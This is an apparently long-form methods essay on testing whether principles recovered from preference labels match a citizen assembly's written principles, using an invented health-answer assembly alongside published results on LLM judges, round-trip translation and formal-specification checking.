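The 95% intervals across set-ups are about plus or minus two or three points, so many of the differences in the table are uncertain. All the scores are low, but these labels came from many people who had no shared text to follow. A single labeller applying four written principles should be much more predictable.

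Clifford and colleagues do not report how often the models matched the labels without any principles, so it is hard to tell how much the lists contributed. With an ICAI list, GPT-4o matched 64.1% of their held-out AlpacaEval labels. Findeis and colleagues had earlier found that GPT-4o matched 72.6% of AlpacaEval labels without a list. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different test items and prompts, but the list may have made the model worse at matching labels on at least one of the three datasets.

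The decision tree's poor result has a mathematical explanation. Suppose *d* principles each vote for A or B, with *d* odd. To report a majority for A, an end point of the tree must have checked at least (d + 1)/2 votes for A, because otherwise the unchecked votes could reverse the result. Each of these end points covers at most 2^((d−1)/2) of the 2^(d−1) voting patterns that A wins, so the tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) end points. With 29 principles, that is 16,384. A strict order of priority over the same principles needs only 59 end points. Researchers keep trees small to make them readable and to avoid fitting noise, and a small tree will tend to resemble a priority order.

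The choice of executor therefore matters for the invented assembly, whose doctor principle overrides the rest. Suppose the recovered list includes that principle along with the ones on sources and plain language. On the chest-pain item, a majority vote still picks Response A, while a priority vote picks Response B if the doctor principle has the best record on the training labels, as it did in the invented table of candidates. Majority vote did slightly better on the public datasets, but a checker who used only majority vote could wrongly conclude that the recovered list fails on items where the doctor principle should override the others, so it would be sensible to run both.

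### The executor's share of the accuracy

Using the same 30 ICAI principles, the language model and the majority vote gave the same answer on 73.4% of the items, so the list allowed different answers on more than a quarter of them. With ICAI+ principles, agreement rose to 78.4%.

One can work out more from the averages for the ICAI principles. If the language model is right on 64.5% of items, the majority vote on 60.7%, and they agree on 73.4%, then the items divide as follows:

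| Result | Share of items |
|---|---|
| Both right | 49% |
| Both wrong | 24% |
| Only the language model right | 15% |
| Only the majority vote right | 11% |

When the two disagreed, the language model was therefore right about 57% of the time, even though the selection procedure had chosen principles to suit a majority vote.

The language model has an advantage over a vote count because it reads both responses with the whole list in view. It can give one principle more weight for a particular pair, interpret a vague phrase sensibly, or use a standard that isn't on the list. Clifford and colleagues conclude that some of the accuracy comes from the judge's implicit policy rather than the constitution. They cite the ICAI+ results as support, since the language model's lead almost disappeared once the principles were clearer.

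In their PRISM results, GPT-5.4-nano matched 69.3% of new labels when given its ICAI list, but a majority vote over the same principles matched only 59.0%. The lists from DeepSeek v3.1 Chat and GPT-4o-mini had little in common, yet they scored 65.7% and 66.0%. The first ten principles on the GPT-4o-mini list include selecting the response that has "practical cashflow management advice" and the one that "avoids mentioning previous recipe failures". Principles like these can apply to only a few conversations, so the model presumably labeled many of the others by its own standards.

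The wording of the prompt affects how much the executor can use its own judgment. Clifford and colleagues asked which response was "better overall" given the principles, which invites a general judgment. Findeis and colleagues used a stricter prompt for the individual users and the PRISM groups, telling the model to choose randomly if no rule applied and not to follow its own opinion. The stricter prompt is better for a check, though a model may not obey it.

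Another reason the two executors differ is that a model may interpret a principle differently when it is given other principles as well. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested six judge models on 500 conversations, using 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's Model Spec. They asked each judge whether a conversation broke any rule in the set, and then asked about each rule separately. In one example, a user asks whether melatonin is safe for a ten-year-old, and the assistant replies that it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it was given only that rule, but found no violation when it was given all 57.

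The two methods contradicted each other on roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules and 40% to 80% with all 57. The judges were nearly always more lenient when they saw the full set. Part of the increase is probably due to the number of questions, because a single false alarm among 57 separate questions is enough to create a contradiction. Leniency may also matter less when the judge chooses between two responses, because it can be equally lenient towards both. Even so, this is a concern for the doctor principle, which is supposed to override the others but could influence the judge less when it appears in a list with them.

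### Different models, different votes

The annotator's votes also depend on which model is used. Clifford and colleagues took ten ICAI principles from each of the six discoverers and had all six models apply all 60. When two models agreed that a principle applied to an item, they agreed on which response it favoured 72.2% of the time. (The paper's list of contributions gives 73.0%, but its detailed tables give that figure for ICAI+ principles.) Repeated runs of the same model agreed 80.5% of the time.

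Different models disagree on about 28% of these votes, and a single model disagrees with itself on about 20%. Clifford and colleagues describe a substantial portion of the disagreement between models as genuine differences in interpretation. Subtracting the second rate from the first attributes only about eight points to interpretation and the rest to instability within each model. This instability is surprising because the researchers used the setting that makes a model's output most predictable. Their prompt may have contributed, since it told the annotator to be decisive and to pick a response even when uncertain, which could make votes on close calls nearly random.

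Agreement also varied widely between models. Pairs that included GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest of the six, agreed about 66% of the time, and the other pairs about 75%. GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3.1 Chat agreed 79.9% of the time, almost as often as one model agreed with itself. A checker can therefore reduce the problem by avoiding very small models and running the annotator several times.

Models also sometimes disagreed about whether a principle applied at all. They agreed 82.8% of the time with ICAI principles and 80.9% with the more precise ICAI+ principles. Clifford and colleagues attribute most of the drop to GPT-5.4-nano struggling with more complex wording.

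Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, directly studied how a rule's wording affects verdicts. They wrote 12 criteria for how a helper should behave in a support conversation, and expressed each as a plain requirement, a negation, a condition and a rule with an exception. Six low-cost models from three companies then judged conversations against them, in Korean and English. The odds that two models disagreed were 5.6 times as high for the three complicated forms as for the plain one. A single model changed its verdict between two wordings with the same meaning in 11% to 15% of cases. Run-to-run variation explained only part of the disagreement between models, and most models were quite stable.

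ICAI+ adds many conditions with "unless", so its principles are likely to have this problem. The invented doctor principle may be worse still, because it is a negation with an override attached. Han and Kim also tested 36 cases in which a client only hinted that an exception applied, and between 43% and 92% of verdicts followed the literal wording, depending on the model. A labeller who thinks the doctor principle covers only open discouragement is reading it literally in the same way, so some executors may share the labeller's mistake while others correct it. The evidence is limited because a language model wrote all the test materials and there are no human labels to show which reading is right.

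A longer text may not settle such differences. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three leading models applied the same detailed constitution to real conversations and still disagreed in 191 instances. A manual check of a sample found that most were genuinely ambiguous, with each model citing a different provision of the constitution. People could settle these cases only by using their own view of how suspicious to be of the user. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* also found that whether a model tends to read a rule narrowly or broadly depends on both the model and the rule.

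It helps to report which models acted as discoverer, annotator and executor, and to repeat the count with at least one other executor. If one model rebuilds 194 labels from the invented list and another rebuilds 175, the first model is supplying some of the interpretation.

### Why a wrong interpretation can score well

Even if all of this went perfectly, high reconstruction accuracy would not show that the labeller understood the assembly. The second invented principle is to treat disputed questions fairly. Suppose the assembly meant giving each position the weight the evidence supports, but the labeller took "fairly" to mean equal space for each side. On a question about whether homeopathy can treat an infection, the labeller prefers a response with two paragraphs for and two against over one explaining that the evidence points strongly one way. Both readings lead to the same preference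 on 30 of the 50 disputed items, and the labeller gets the other 20 wrong.

The mistake is easy to make because the word does little to rule it out. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* raises the same difficulty about instructing a model to be "just", which leaves the model to work out what justice requires.

The discoverer now works from the mislabelled items and proposes "select the response that gives each side equal space", which correctly describes what the labeller did. The annotator can apply this easily because comparing the length of two passages is easier than judging fairness. The executor can rebuild all 20 wrong labels from it. If the list again fails only on the six doctor items, it matches 194 of the 200 labels, the same number as for a labeller who understood the principle.

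The rebuilt labels match the ones the assembly would have wanted on only 174 items, or 87%. But the checker can't calculate that figure from the label round trip, because it requires independent labels, for instance from the assembly's members.

Subtracting the baseline doesn't help, and it can make the misreading look better than the faithful reading. Suppose the model without principles had judged those 20 items as the assembly intended. It matched 170 of the faithful labeller's labels, so it matches only 150 from the labeller who counts space. The recovered list accounts for 44 of the remaining 50, or 88%, compared with 80% for the faithful labeller. An unusual misreading leaves more labels for the list to explain, and a simple one makes those labels easier to explain.

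Findeis and colleagues reversed the labels for truthfulness, helpfulness and politeness, so that every label contradicted the original principles. Their method still rebuilt 84% of the reversed labels, compared with 92% of the correct ones. Someone who saw only the 84% would have no reason to suspect that the labels favoured false, unhelpful and rude answers.

Carelessness, by contrast, lowers the score. A labeller might understand all four invented principles but enter the wrong letter on 20 random items. No short list of principles can predict which 20, so the recovered list will match only about 174 labels, or 87%. The labeller who misread "fairly" also made 20 mistakes but scores 97%. Yet random errors are less harmful in an evaluation, where they mostly add noise, while the misreading would consistently penalise models for weighing evidence properly.

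Comparing the rebuilt labels with the originals therefore tests how well the principles were recovered from the labels, not how well the assembly's principles were interpreted. It can show that a list summarizes the labels poorly, that the labels are noisy, or that the rebuilt labels depend more on the executor than on the list.

The count could hint at a misreading if the discoverer described the labels with a vague phrase such as "select the fairer response". An executor that read "fairer" as the assembly did would then fail on the 20 wrong labels. A checker can produce this effect deliberately by giving the executor the assembly's own four sentences instead of the recovered list. If the recovered list matches 194 labels and the assembly's text only 174, and most of the extra failures are on disputed questions, somebody should look at how the labeller read that principle. The gap shows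 only that a model and a labeller read the text differently, and the labeller may be right. If both misread the text in the same way, there is no gap.

It still makes sense to run the label round trip before comparing texts. If a recovered list rebuilds the labels no better than the baseline, it may not describe what the labeller did, and in that case a difference between the list and the assembly's principles is not evidence about the labeller.

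## Comparing recovered principles with the assembly's text

If a recovered list of principles reproduces the labels well, it is worth comparing with the assembly's text. A person or model has to judge which principles match, and the result depends on the method they use. Findeis and colleagues compared recovered principles with known ones by overall impression. A more explicit procedure will still involve judgment, but it shows exactly where two judges disagree.

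Suppose the discoverer returns five principles from the 200 labels of the invented labeller who read "treat disputed questions fairly" as a call for equal space. The principles are to back up claims with references, be easy to read, give each side of a dispute equal space, be longer, and use numbered lists.

### Splitting the texts into claims

The first step is to split both texts into single claims that someone could follow or ignore separately. Three of the invented assembly's principles are already single claims. "Never talk a person out of seeing a doctor (overrides the rest)" contains two, a prohibition and a priority. If the discoverer returned only the prohibition, a judge who treated the sentence as one unit would have to call it a match or a miss, and both would be partly wrong.

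The two texts also need the same grammatical form. The assembly wrote instructions for a single answer, while ICAI produces comparisons that begin "Select the response that". The checker should rewrite the assembly's claims as comparisons before seeing the recovered list, because afterwards it is easy to drift towards the discoverer's wording. Five claims on each side make 25 pairs, few enough for a person to check them all.

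### Six categories for a pair

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* uses six categories to compare a legal rule with a reworded version of it. The categories also work for principles, with small changes.

| Category | How the recovered principle relates to the original | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Following either one means following the other | "Back up claims with references" and "cite sources" |
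| Stronger | Following it means following the original, but not the reverse | "Cite three medical journals" and "cite sources" |
| Weaker | Following the original means following it, but not the reverse | "Never tell a person not to see a doctor" and the doctor principle |
| Contradictory | The two favour opposite responses | "Avoid references" and "cite sources" |
| Related | They share a subject, but neither guarantees the other | "Give each side equal space" and "treat disputed questions fairly" |
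| Unrelated | They have different subjects | "Use numbered lists" and "cite sources" |

The categories are more useful than a yes-or-no judgment because they show the direction of a change. For example, the narrow reading of the doctor principle is weaker than the original, so it permits answers the assembly wanted to rule out.

The fairness pair is harder to classify. The invented assembly used "fairly" to mean giving each position the weight the evidence supports. An answer that gives homeopathy half the space follows the recovered principle but breaks the original, so the two are at most related. A judge who saw only the wording could reasonably call "equal space" stronger, as a strict form of fairness. Avoiding that mistake requires knowing what the assembly meant by "fairly", which is what the check is trying to establish. It therefore makes sense to record a reason for each category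 and to treat disagreements between judges as findings.

### When formal consistency and meaning came apart

The experiment behind these categories compared two kinds of check on the same legal rules. A language model (Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2) translated each Texas rule into a logical formula, translated the formula back into words, and translated those words into a second formula. A solver, software that can prove two formulas equivalent, then compared the two formulas. If they differed, a model diagnosed which of the three translations was wrong and repaired it, with up to three attempts. The researchers compared this method with cruder repair methods.

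Separately, a small language model compared the original rule with the reworded one. It estimated how likely each was to imply or contradict the other, and fixed thresholds turned the estimates into a category. To count as equivalent, a pair needed a probability of at least 0.7 that each text implied the other and a probability below 0.2 that they conflicted.

The solver's check resembles the label round trip, since it compares two things that both come after the first translation. The comparison of wordings resembles the principle round trip. The table shows the percentage of cases in each category, split by whether the formulas matched.

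| Category of the reworded rule | Formulas equivalent | Formulas not shown equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 42.4 | 38.4 |
| Stronger | 21.7 | 15.5 |
| Weaker | 10.7 | 9.7 |
| Related | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| Unrelated | 10.0 | 15.5 |
| Contradictory | 6.1 | 13.2 |

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* counts the last two categories as drift, which occurred in about 16% of the cases that passed the formal check and 29% of those that failed. Passing is therefore some evidence that the meaning was preserved, but far from proof. The figures pool several models and repair methods, so the same rule appears many times and the 1,585 cases are not independent.

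The comparison of wordings also made mistakes. "Stronger" was more common among the rules that passed, which the researchers attribute to wordy rewriting that the small model mistook for extra requirements. One of the researchers also judged 25 of the formulas against the original rules without knowing the solver's result. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were fully faithful, as were 8 of the 11 that had failed. The other four each had a minor detail wrong. The automatic comparison probably exaggerates drift, although 25 cases and one judge are too little evidence to be sure. Recovered principles with many qualifications could mislead a model judge in the same way.

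The researchers warn that a successful round trip does not guarantee that a formula captures the original intent. If the first translation drops a condition, the reworded rule and the second formula will lack it too, so the two formulas will match even though both are wrong. A labeller who ignores part of a principle creates the same problem for the label round trip.

It would be a mistake to copy this design's repair loop, which repeats until the formulas agree. Repeating makes sense when the goal is a usable formula, but rerunning a discoverer until its list matches the assembly's text would defeat the purpose of the check.

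### Recall and precision

With every pair sorted, two fractions summarise the comparison:

recall = original principles with an equivalent in the recovered list / all original principles

precision = recovered principles with an equivalent in the original text / all recovered principles

Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, define the same two measures, precision and recall, for a different round trip. One network explains a machine-checkable proof in words, another reconstructs the proof from the explanation, and a program compares the facts in the two proofs. They require high precision, because an invented fact could mislead a reader, but let recall vary, because a good explanation may leave out some steps. This ranking doesn't suit an assembly, because an extra principle may be a harmless side effect of how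 the items were chosen, while a missing one may be what the members cared about most.

In the invented example, two of the assembly's four principles are recovered, those on sources and plain language, so strict recall is 50%. Two of the five recovered principles have a basis in the text, so strict precision is 40%. If the override counts as a separate claim, recall falls to 2 of 5, or 40%.

A lenient judge who accepted "equal space" as a match for fairness would report higher scores, 3 of 4 and 3 of 5, but would hide the only entry that reveals the labeller's misreading. A checker should therefore report the strict figures first and list the near matches underneath.

 

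A longer recovered list raises recall, because each original principle has more chances to appear, but it usually lowers precision, because it adds entries with no basis in the assembly's text. Duplicates, however, inflate precision. A list with five rewordings of "cite sources" would score 5 of 5 on precision and only 1 of 4 on recall. The two fractions are therefore easier to interpret when reported together with the length of the list.

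### Where each entry points

The same total can come from very different faults, so the entries deserve more attention than the fractions.

| Invented entry | Result | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Back up claims with references | Equivalent | Whether a model would propose it without seeing any labels |
| Be easy to read | Equivalent | The same |
| Give each side equal space | Related | The labeller's written reading, then the labels on disputed questions |
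| Be longer | No basis | Items where the better-sourced response is the shorter one |
| Use numbered lists | No basis | Whether it predicts labels on held-out items |
| The doctor principle | Missing | The number of relevant items and the relevance threshold |

Only "equal space" is evidence of how the labeller interpreted the assembly's principles. The preference for longer answers probably comes from the items, because surface features such as length often accompany the features that determine the labels. The discoverer was fitting noise if numbered lists don't predict the held-out labels, but if they do, the labeller may have a preference that the assembly never expressed. ICAI's default filter probably removed the doctor principle.

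The Texas experiment gives reason for caution about using a model to decide which step was at fault. GPT-5.2's diagnoses placed the fault in the first translation 83% of the time on traffic rules and 97% of the time on wildlife rules. It had been prompted to examine the three translations in order and stop at the first fault. When the researchers prompted it to consider all three together, the first translation's share on traffic rules fell from 84% to 9% on the cases they re-examined. Claude Opus 4.6's diagnoses were spread more evenly, but a human judge agreed with them in only 7 of 11 cases. A checker who always examines the labeller first could easily end up blaming the labeller for most faults, so it is safer, though slower, to check each explanation against the labels.

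### Who or what decides that two principles match

Embedding similarity, which ICAI uses to group its candidates, is the method that takes the least work, and it is good for finding likely matches for a principle in a long list. But the score mostly reflects subject matter, so "cite sources" and "avoid citing sources" may look similar. It also doesn't show whether a recovered principle is stronger or weaker than the assembly's.

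A language model can read both sentences and explain its verdict. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, tested several ways of doing this on short descriptions of what computer code should do. Their own method translates a formal version of the description back into words. A model then identifies the substantive clauses in the original description and the translation, and checks whether each text covers the other's clauses. The model gives a score from -1 for serious conflict to 1 for perfect coverage, and the researchers average eight such scores. They developed this method after finding that models were too sensitive to phrasing when asked whether two texts were equivalent.

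The clause method did best overall, by a small margin. A correct formal version had about a 66% chance of scoring higher than an incorrect one (AUC 0.659), compared with 50% for guessing. Asking the model directly gave an AUC of 0.622, and checking whether the texts implied each other gave 0.608. The implication check did best on the human-written descriptions, at 0.737. A stronger judge than GPT-oss, the open model used here, might do better, but an assembly's principles are vaguer than these precise statements about code.

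Liu and colleagues also found that the judge did worse without the surrounding code and documentation, scoring 0.618. For an assembly, the equivalent context would be the record of its deliberation. A judge who reads that members worried about false balance is much less likely to accept "equal space" as fairness.

Human raters can notice an odd implication that a model misses, and comparing two raters' separate judgments shows how much a match depends on the reader. But raters can still miss what is wrong with a list if they see only one part at a time. When Bell and colleagues had people rate 20 principles one at a time, factuality ranked only tenth, even though it had been an important reason for choosing between whole constitutions. Raters should therefore see both complete lists after judging the pairs, and say what they think is missing. They also weren't at the assembly, so they may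 accept a familiar phrase that its members would reject.

Members are the best judges of the doubtful pairs because they can say what they meant. Asking them about a concrete case is probably better than asking whether two sentences match, because they could accept "equal space" as casually as anyone else. When two candidate formulas both look plausible, the system built by Liu and colleagues finds a case where the formulas give different results and asks the user which result is right. For the invented assembly, that case is the homeopathy item. Members who prefer the answer that follows the evidence have rejected the equal-space reading, whatever they think of the wording. The evidence for this technique is thin, because it applied to only a few of the researchers' tasks and a program with the correct answer stood in for the user. The technique also can't help if the members disagree with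 one another.

### Priority, exceptions and scope

Recovered principles can score perfectly and still omit much of what an assembly decided. Suppose a different run returned exactly the four invented principles, but without the override. Recall and precision, counted by principle, would both be 100%, yet a majority vote over that list would get the chest-pain item wrong.

Clifford and colleagues point out that flat lists of principles give no rule for resolving conflicts between them. ICAI sorts its list by net correct votes, so the order doesn't show which principle should prevail either. Someone who read it as an order of priority would put the doctor principle last.

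The checker can test priority separately by having the annotator apply the assembly's own principles to each item, then counting which principle the label follows when they conflict. Suppose the doctor principle conflicts with the others on six items and the labels follow it every time. Labels chosen by coin toss would do this only once in 64 tries. The same count for conflicts between the sources and plain-language principles would show how the labeller ranked two principles the assembly left unranked.

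Recovered principles sometimes keep exceptions if the discoverer can rewrite them. Clifford and colleagues print two lists for the same dataset. None of the first ten ordinary ICAI principles contains an "unless" or "except", while five of the first ten from ICAI+ do. Under one of those five, the judge should follow numerical limits unless doing so introduces factual errors, which ranks accuracy above the limits. A list can therefore include some priorities within its individual principles, but only where the discoverer happened to encounter enough conflicts.

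Exceptions are easily distorted in translation, even into a language designed to express them. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* reports 26 rules for which every repair method failed with at least one model. In some, the model restated an exception as a positive rule, and the next translation reversed its meaning. Others had nested conditions or a numerical limit that depended on something else.

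A change in scope is easier to miss. The invented assembly wanted fairness on disputed questions, but "give each side equal space" could also apply where there is no real dispute. A judge comparing the two sentences may not notice this, but comparing their coverage can expose it. If the annotator applies the original principle to 50 items and the recovered one to 90, the recovered principle is broader, and the extra 40 items show where.

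### What a chance match looks like

The two matches behind a strict recall of 50% may be no more than any list about health answers would get. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) dealt with a similar problem in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, which tested how language models convert numbers to words and back. They gave each of 19 models a number from 0 to 100 and asked for a phrase describing that probability. In a separate query, they asked the model what number the phrase stood for. Each model did this 150 times, and its error was the average distance between the starting number and the returned one.

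To estimate the probability that a model would do as well by chance, the researchers kept its actual answers and shuffled which starting number went with which answer, 5,000 times. This preserves how often the model gives each answer but breaks any connection with the input. The probability is the share of shuffles with an error at least as low as the real one. The researchers didn't use 33.3, the average distance between two random numbers in that range, as the chance level because a model that always answered 50 would have an error of only 25, whatever the input.

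Mistral-7B had an error of 27, better than the obvious chance level, but about 10% of the shuffles did at least as well. GPT-5.4 nano had almost the same error, but hardly any shuffles matched it, so its answers did depend on the input, even though they were poor. The size of the error alone therefore doesn't show whether a model's answers depend on the input.

A recovered list can match the assembly's text just because its principles are generic. "Cite sources" and "be easy to read" would match many texts about health answers, whoever wrote the labels. Comparing the list with other texts gives an estimate of how much it would match by chance. Those texts should cover the same subject and have about the same number of principles. Using principles for a coding assistant, for example, would make the estimate far too low. The comparison texts could come from other groups that answered the same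 question, or from drafts that the assembly considered and rejected.

Suppose the checker collects 19 other invented texts, each with four principles, and a judge matches the recovered list against all 20 without knowing which is the assembly's. The judge has to search for the best matches afresh in every text, since reusing the original pairs would favour the assembly. If seven of the other texts also get at least two strict matches, the probability is

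(7 + 1) / (19 + 1) = 40%

The two matches are then almost no evidence that the list came from this assembly's principles. If the list had also included the doctor principle, and none of the other texts had three matches, the probability would be 1 in 20. Most of the evidence would come from the doctor principle, because the other texts don't share it.

If several groups have each written principles and had their own labels made from them, the checker can shuffle which recovered list is paired with which text, as Petridis and colleagues did with numbers. Ideally, the labellers would all work on the same items, so that differences between the recovered lists come from the labels. Five lists can be paired with five texts in 120 ways, so the probability that the true pairing gets the highest total score by chance is 1 in 120. Three groups allow only six pairings, so even a perfect result could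 happen by chance 17% of the time.

Testing several labellers calls for a stricter threshold, because each test is another chance for a match by luck. Petridis and colleagues divided the usual 5% threshold by their 19 models, which gave about 0.26%. Llama3-8B's result of 0.9% did not meet it. A checker with three labellers would need a probability of at most about 1.7% for each, which takes at least 59 comparison texts with a single recovered list.

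## Testing whether the check catches a wrong interpretation

A recovered list can match the assembly's text much better than chance even when the labeller has misinterpreted that text. Suppose the invented labeller that reads "fairly" as equal space is a model, and the same model acts as discoverer. As labeller, it gets 20 of the 50 disputed questions wrong. As discoverer, it finds that the winning responses give both sides equal space. Because it uses "fair" to mean equal space, it proposes "select the response that treats disputed questions fairly". The two errors cancel, and the recovered principle appears to match the assembly's principle perfectly.

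This is a false pass, in which the check accepts a wrong interpretation. The label round trip won't reveal it either, since the wrong labels are consistent.

A false alarm is the opposite mistake, in which a faithful interpretation fails the check. This would happen if someone blamed a faithful labeller for the missing doctor principle when ICAI's default filter had removed it.

To find out how often the check makes each mistake, the checker has to try it on interpretations already known to be right or wrong. Nobody seems to have published such a test for an assembly's principles, but researchers in translation and software have studied the same problem.

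### The warning from machine translation

In the early 2000s, people often tested free translation websites by translating a sentence into another language and back. *Round-Trip Translation* (Somers, 2005) gives examples of a bad translation that passed this test and an acceptable one that failed it. One website turned the idiom "tit for tat" into meaningless Portuguese, "melharuco para o tat", and then back into "tit for tat". A user who couldn't read Portuguese would have thought it worked perfectly. "Select this link to look at our home page" became quite acceptable Italian but came back as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page".

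Somers then tested whether such errors average out over longer texts. He put four texts of about 100 sentences each through five translation systems and scored both the forward translation and the round trip. The two scores had a correlation of -0.04 on BLEU, a standard measure that counts the words and phrases a translation shares with a reference text. On a second measure the correlation was 0.61, which Somers still considered too low to be useful.

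The round trip often scored better than the forward translation, especially when the forward translation was poor. If a system couldn't analyse a sentence, it translated word by word, and translating back word by word recovered most of the original words. Somers acknowledged that both of his measures reward shared words whether or not the result makes sense, and he wanted to repeat the experiment with human ratings.

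The word "fair" can come through a principle round trip unchanged in the same way. If the discoverer describes the labeller's behaviour as "fair", it repeats the assembly's word without showing how the labeller interpreted it. "Give each side equal space" is less similar to the original wording but much more informative. The checker should therefore ask the discoverer to describe features that a reader could point to in the responses, and ask again if it answers with words like "fair" or "appropriate".

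Word-matching scores also caused false alarms in translation. *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation* (2020) points out that BLEU penalises a sentence that comes back as a paraphrase, even if its meaning is intact. A judge who expects recovered principles to use the assembly's wording would make the same mistake.

Round trips have become more reliable as translation systems have improved. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, attribute the copying problem to older systems. They tested three language models, each with and without extended reasoning, and found that round-trip scores correlated at 0.94 with the models' user ratings on the leaderboard LMArena. The correlation rests on only six data points, but the result is far better than what Somers found. The models ranked in much the same order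 on idioms, ambiguous words and other cases that used to cause trouble.

These results are about ranking models by their average over many passages. Skorobogat and colleagues still warn that a correct round trip doesn't guarantee that the translations in between were correct. An assembly usually needs to check one interpretation of a few principles, so a good average is much less reassuring.

### What claimcheck measured

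The best measurements of a comparable check come from software and mathematics. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) studied formal specifications, which define in a machine-readable language what a program must do or what a theorem claims. Software can prove that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification matches what its author wanted. For example, if the specification for a list-sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list would pass.

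Their tool, claimcheck, uses two models. The first translates the specification into plain English without being given the original request. The second compares that description with the request, without being given the specification. In one example, the request was to remove the front element of an array, but the specification removed the last one. The first model described the specification accurately, and the second flagged the mismatch. If the first model had been given the request, it might have wrongly described the specification as removing the front element.

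The researchers tested the tool on 3,234 rows, each pairing a request with a specification in one of four formal languages. In 1,380 rows the specification doesn't match the request, usually because a mechanical rule changed it, for instance by negating a statement. The other 1,854 rows are faithful, including 1,029 in which the researchers rewrote the specification without changing its meaning. Without these rewrites, a judge could score well by noticing which specifications had been edited.

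The table compares claimcheck with a single model that sees both the request and the specification. The score is the average of the percentage of faithful rows accepted and the percentage of faulty rows rejected, so guessing would give about 50. The hints list harmless rewrites and common kinds of mismatch, and claimcheck's second model also receives them.

| Formal language | Single call | Single call with hints | claimcheck | claimcheck, second model also sees the specification |
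|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | 79.7 | 83.2 | 87.9 | 84.8 |
| Isabelle | 81.5 | 85.3 | 91.3 | 87.2 |
| Rocq | 79.6 | 83.0 | 88.0 | 83.5 |
| Dafny | 84.0 | 88.9 | 93.1 | 91.7 |

claimcheck beat the single call by 8.2 to 9.8 points, and by 4.2 to 6.0 points when the single call also had the hints. Most of this gain came from accepting more of the faithful rows. Compared with the single call with hints, claimcheck caught slightly more of the faulty Dafny rows, but on Lean the share it caught fell from 95.9% to 88.4%. So the round trip mainly reduced false alarms, and on Lean it let more errors through.

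When the first model could see the request, the overall score fell by only 0.8 to 3.0 points, but the share of faulty rows caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points. The share of faithful rows accepted stayed level or rose. This is the best available evidence for hiding the original text from the discoverer, because it shows that seeing the text specifically causes false passes.

The benefit also depended on the judge. GPT-5.6 Luna, a weak judge in this test, gained 18.6 to 25.2 points over its own single call. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest, scored between 91.4 and 94.8 in a single call, and its score with the round trip was within a point of its score with the hints. This comparison used the weaker version of the tool, in which the second model also sees the specification, so the fully blind version might still have helped Gemini a little.

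These rates should not be applied to an assembly's principles, because the first model only has to translate a complete specification, while a discoverer has to infer principles from a set of choices. The planted errors were also often easy to detect. Negated statements made up 92% of the faulty rows in Isabelle and 83% in Rocq, and few labellers would mistake a principle such as "cite sources" for its opposite.

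The experiment also did not test whether a model's own misreadings cancel. Using Gemini for both steps changed the score by at most 1.1 points, but this does not show that separate models are unnecessary. The errors came from mechanical rules and an existing benchmark, so Gemini had no misreading of its own to repeat. In the invented example, the same model writes the labels and describes them, so it could repeat a misreading.

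### A result that points the other way

Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Mathesis*, found that a round trip did worse than asking a model directly. They checked formal versions of problems from China's university entrance exam against human judgments, using the model DeepSeek-V3 in every role. They report F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The round trip had a precision of 93% and a recall of 50%, giving an F1 of 0.65. The direct judge had 73% and 100%, giving 0.85.

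The researchers' description is ambiguous about whether they were counting faithful or faulty versions, and the round trip's value as a check depends on which they meant. If they were counting faithful versions, the round trip rejected half of them, but 93% of the versions it accepted were faithful, so it would be a strict check with many false alarms. If they were counting faulty versions, it missed half of them, which would make it a poor safeguard.

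A lenient judge can also get a high F1. If faithful versions were treated as the positive class and made up 73% of the sample, a judge that accepted everything would get exactly the direct judge's figures. The direct judge's higher F1 is therefore not clear evidence that it recognised errors better.

Yu and colleagues' own method did best, with an F1 of 0.92. It splits each problem into premises and conclusions, rates each part separately, and rejects the whole problem if any part has a major inconsistency. This supports splitting an assembly's principles into single claims before comparing them.

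Clover, an earlier system for checking programs, also had uneven results. According to Amster and colleagues, its round trip accepted all 60 correct originals but rejected only 40% to 70% of each class of faulty variants in a single attempt. Because results vary this much, a checker has to measure how well a particular set-up works.

### Setting up a test

The checker needs several sets of labels for the same 200 invented items, made in different ways.

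| Set of labels | How to make it | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Planted misreading | A labeller follows a deliberately wrong reading of one principle | Flag |
| Faithful rewording | A labeller follows the right reading, expressed in different words | Pass |
| Shuffled labels | A computer reassigns the letters A and B to items at random | No match with the text beyond chance |

The labeller and discoverer should be different models, preferably from different companies, with a third model or a person to judge whether the principles match. Starting a new conversation with the same model isn't enough. The translation benchmark *M-GATE* (2026) asks for the back-translation in a separate request without any context, and still lists the mixing of forward and backward quality as a limitation. Different models can also share misreadings, since much of their training data is probably the same,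 but they are less likely to share all of them. Clifford and colleagues found that models often disagreed about which response a principle favours.

Keeping the discoverer blind also means checking file names. Amster and colleagues removed row names from their prompts because in earlier runs a name could reveal how the row was made. A file name like "fairness_equal_space" would reveal the same thing here.

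Planted misreadings should be mistakes that a sensible labeller might make. For the invented principles, they could include:

- counting any link as a source, even if it doesn't support the claim
- reading "fairly" as equal space
- treating the shorter response as the plainer one
- applying the doctor principle only to open discouragement
- letting the doctor principle lose when the other three all favour the other response

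For each misreading, the checker should record how many labels it changes. A misreading that changes 20 labels should be much easier to catch than one that changes two. If a misreading changes none, the check can't detect it without more items.

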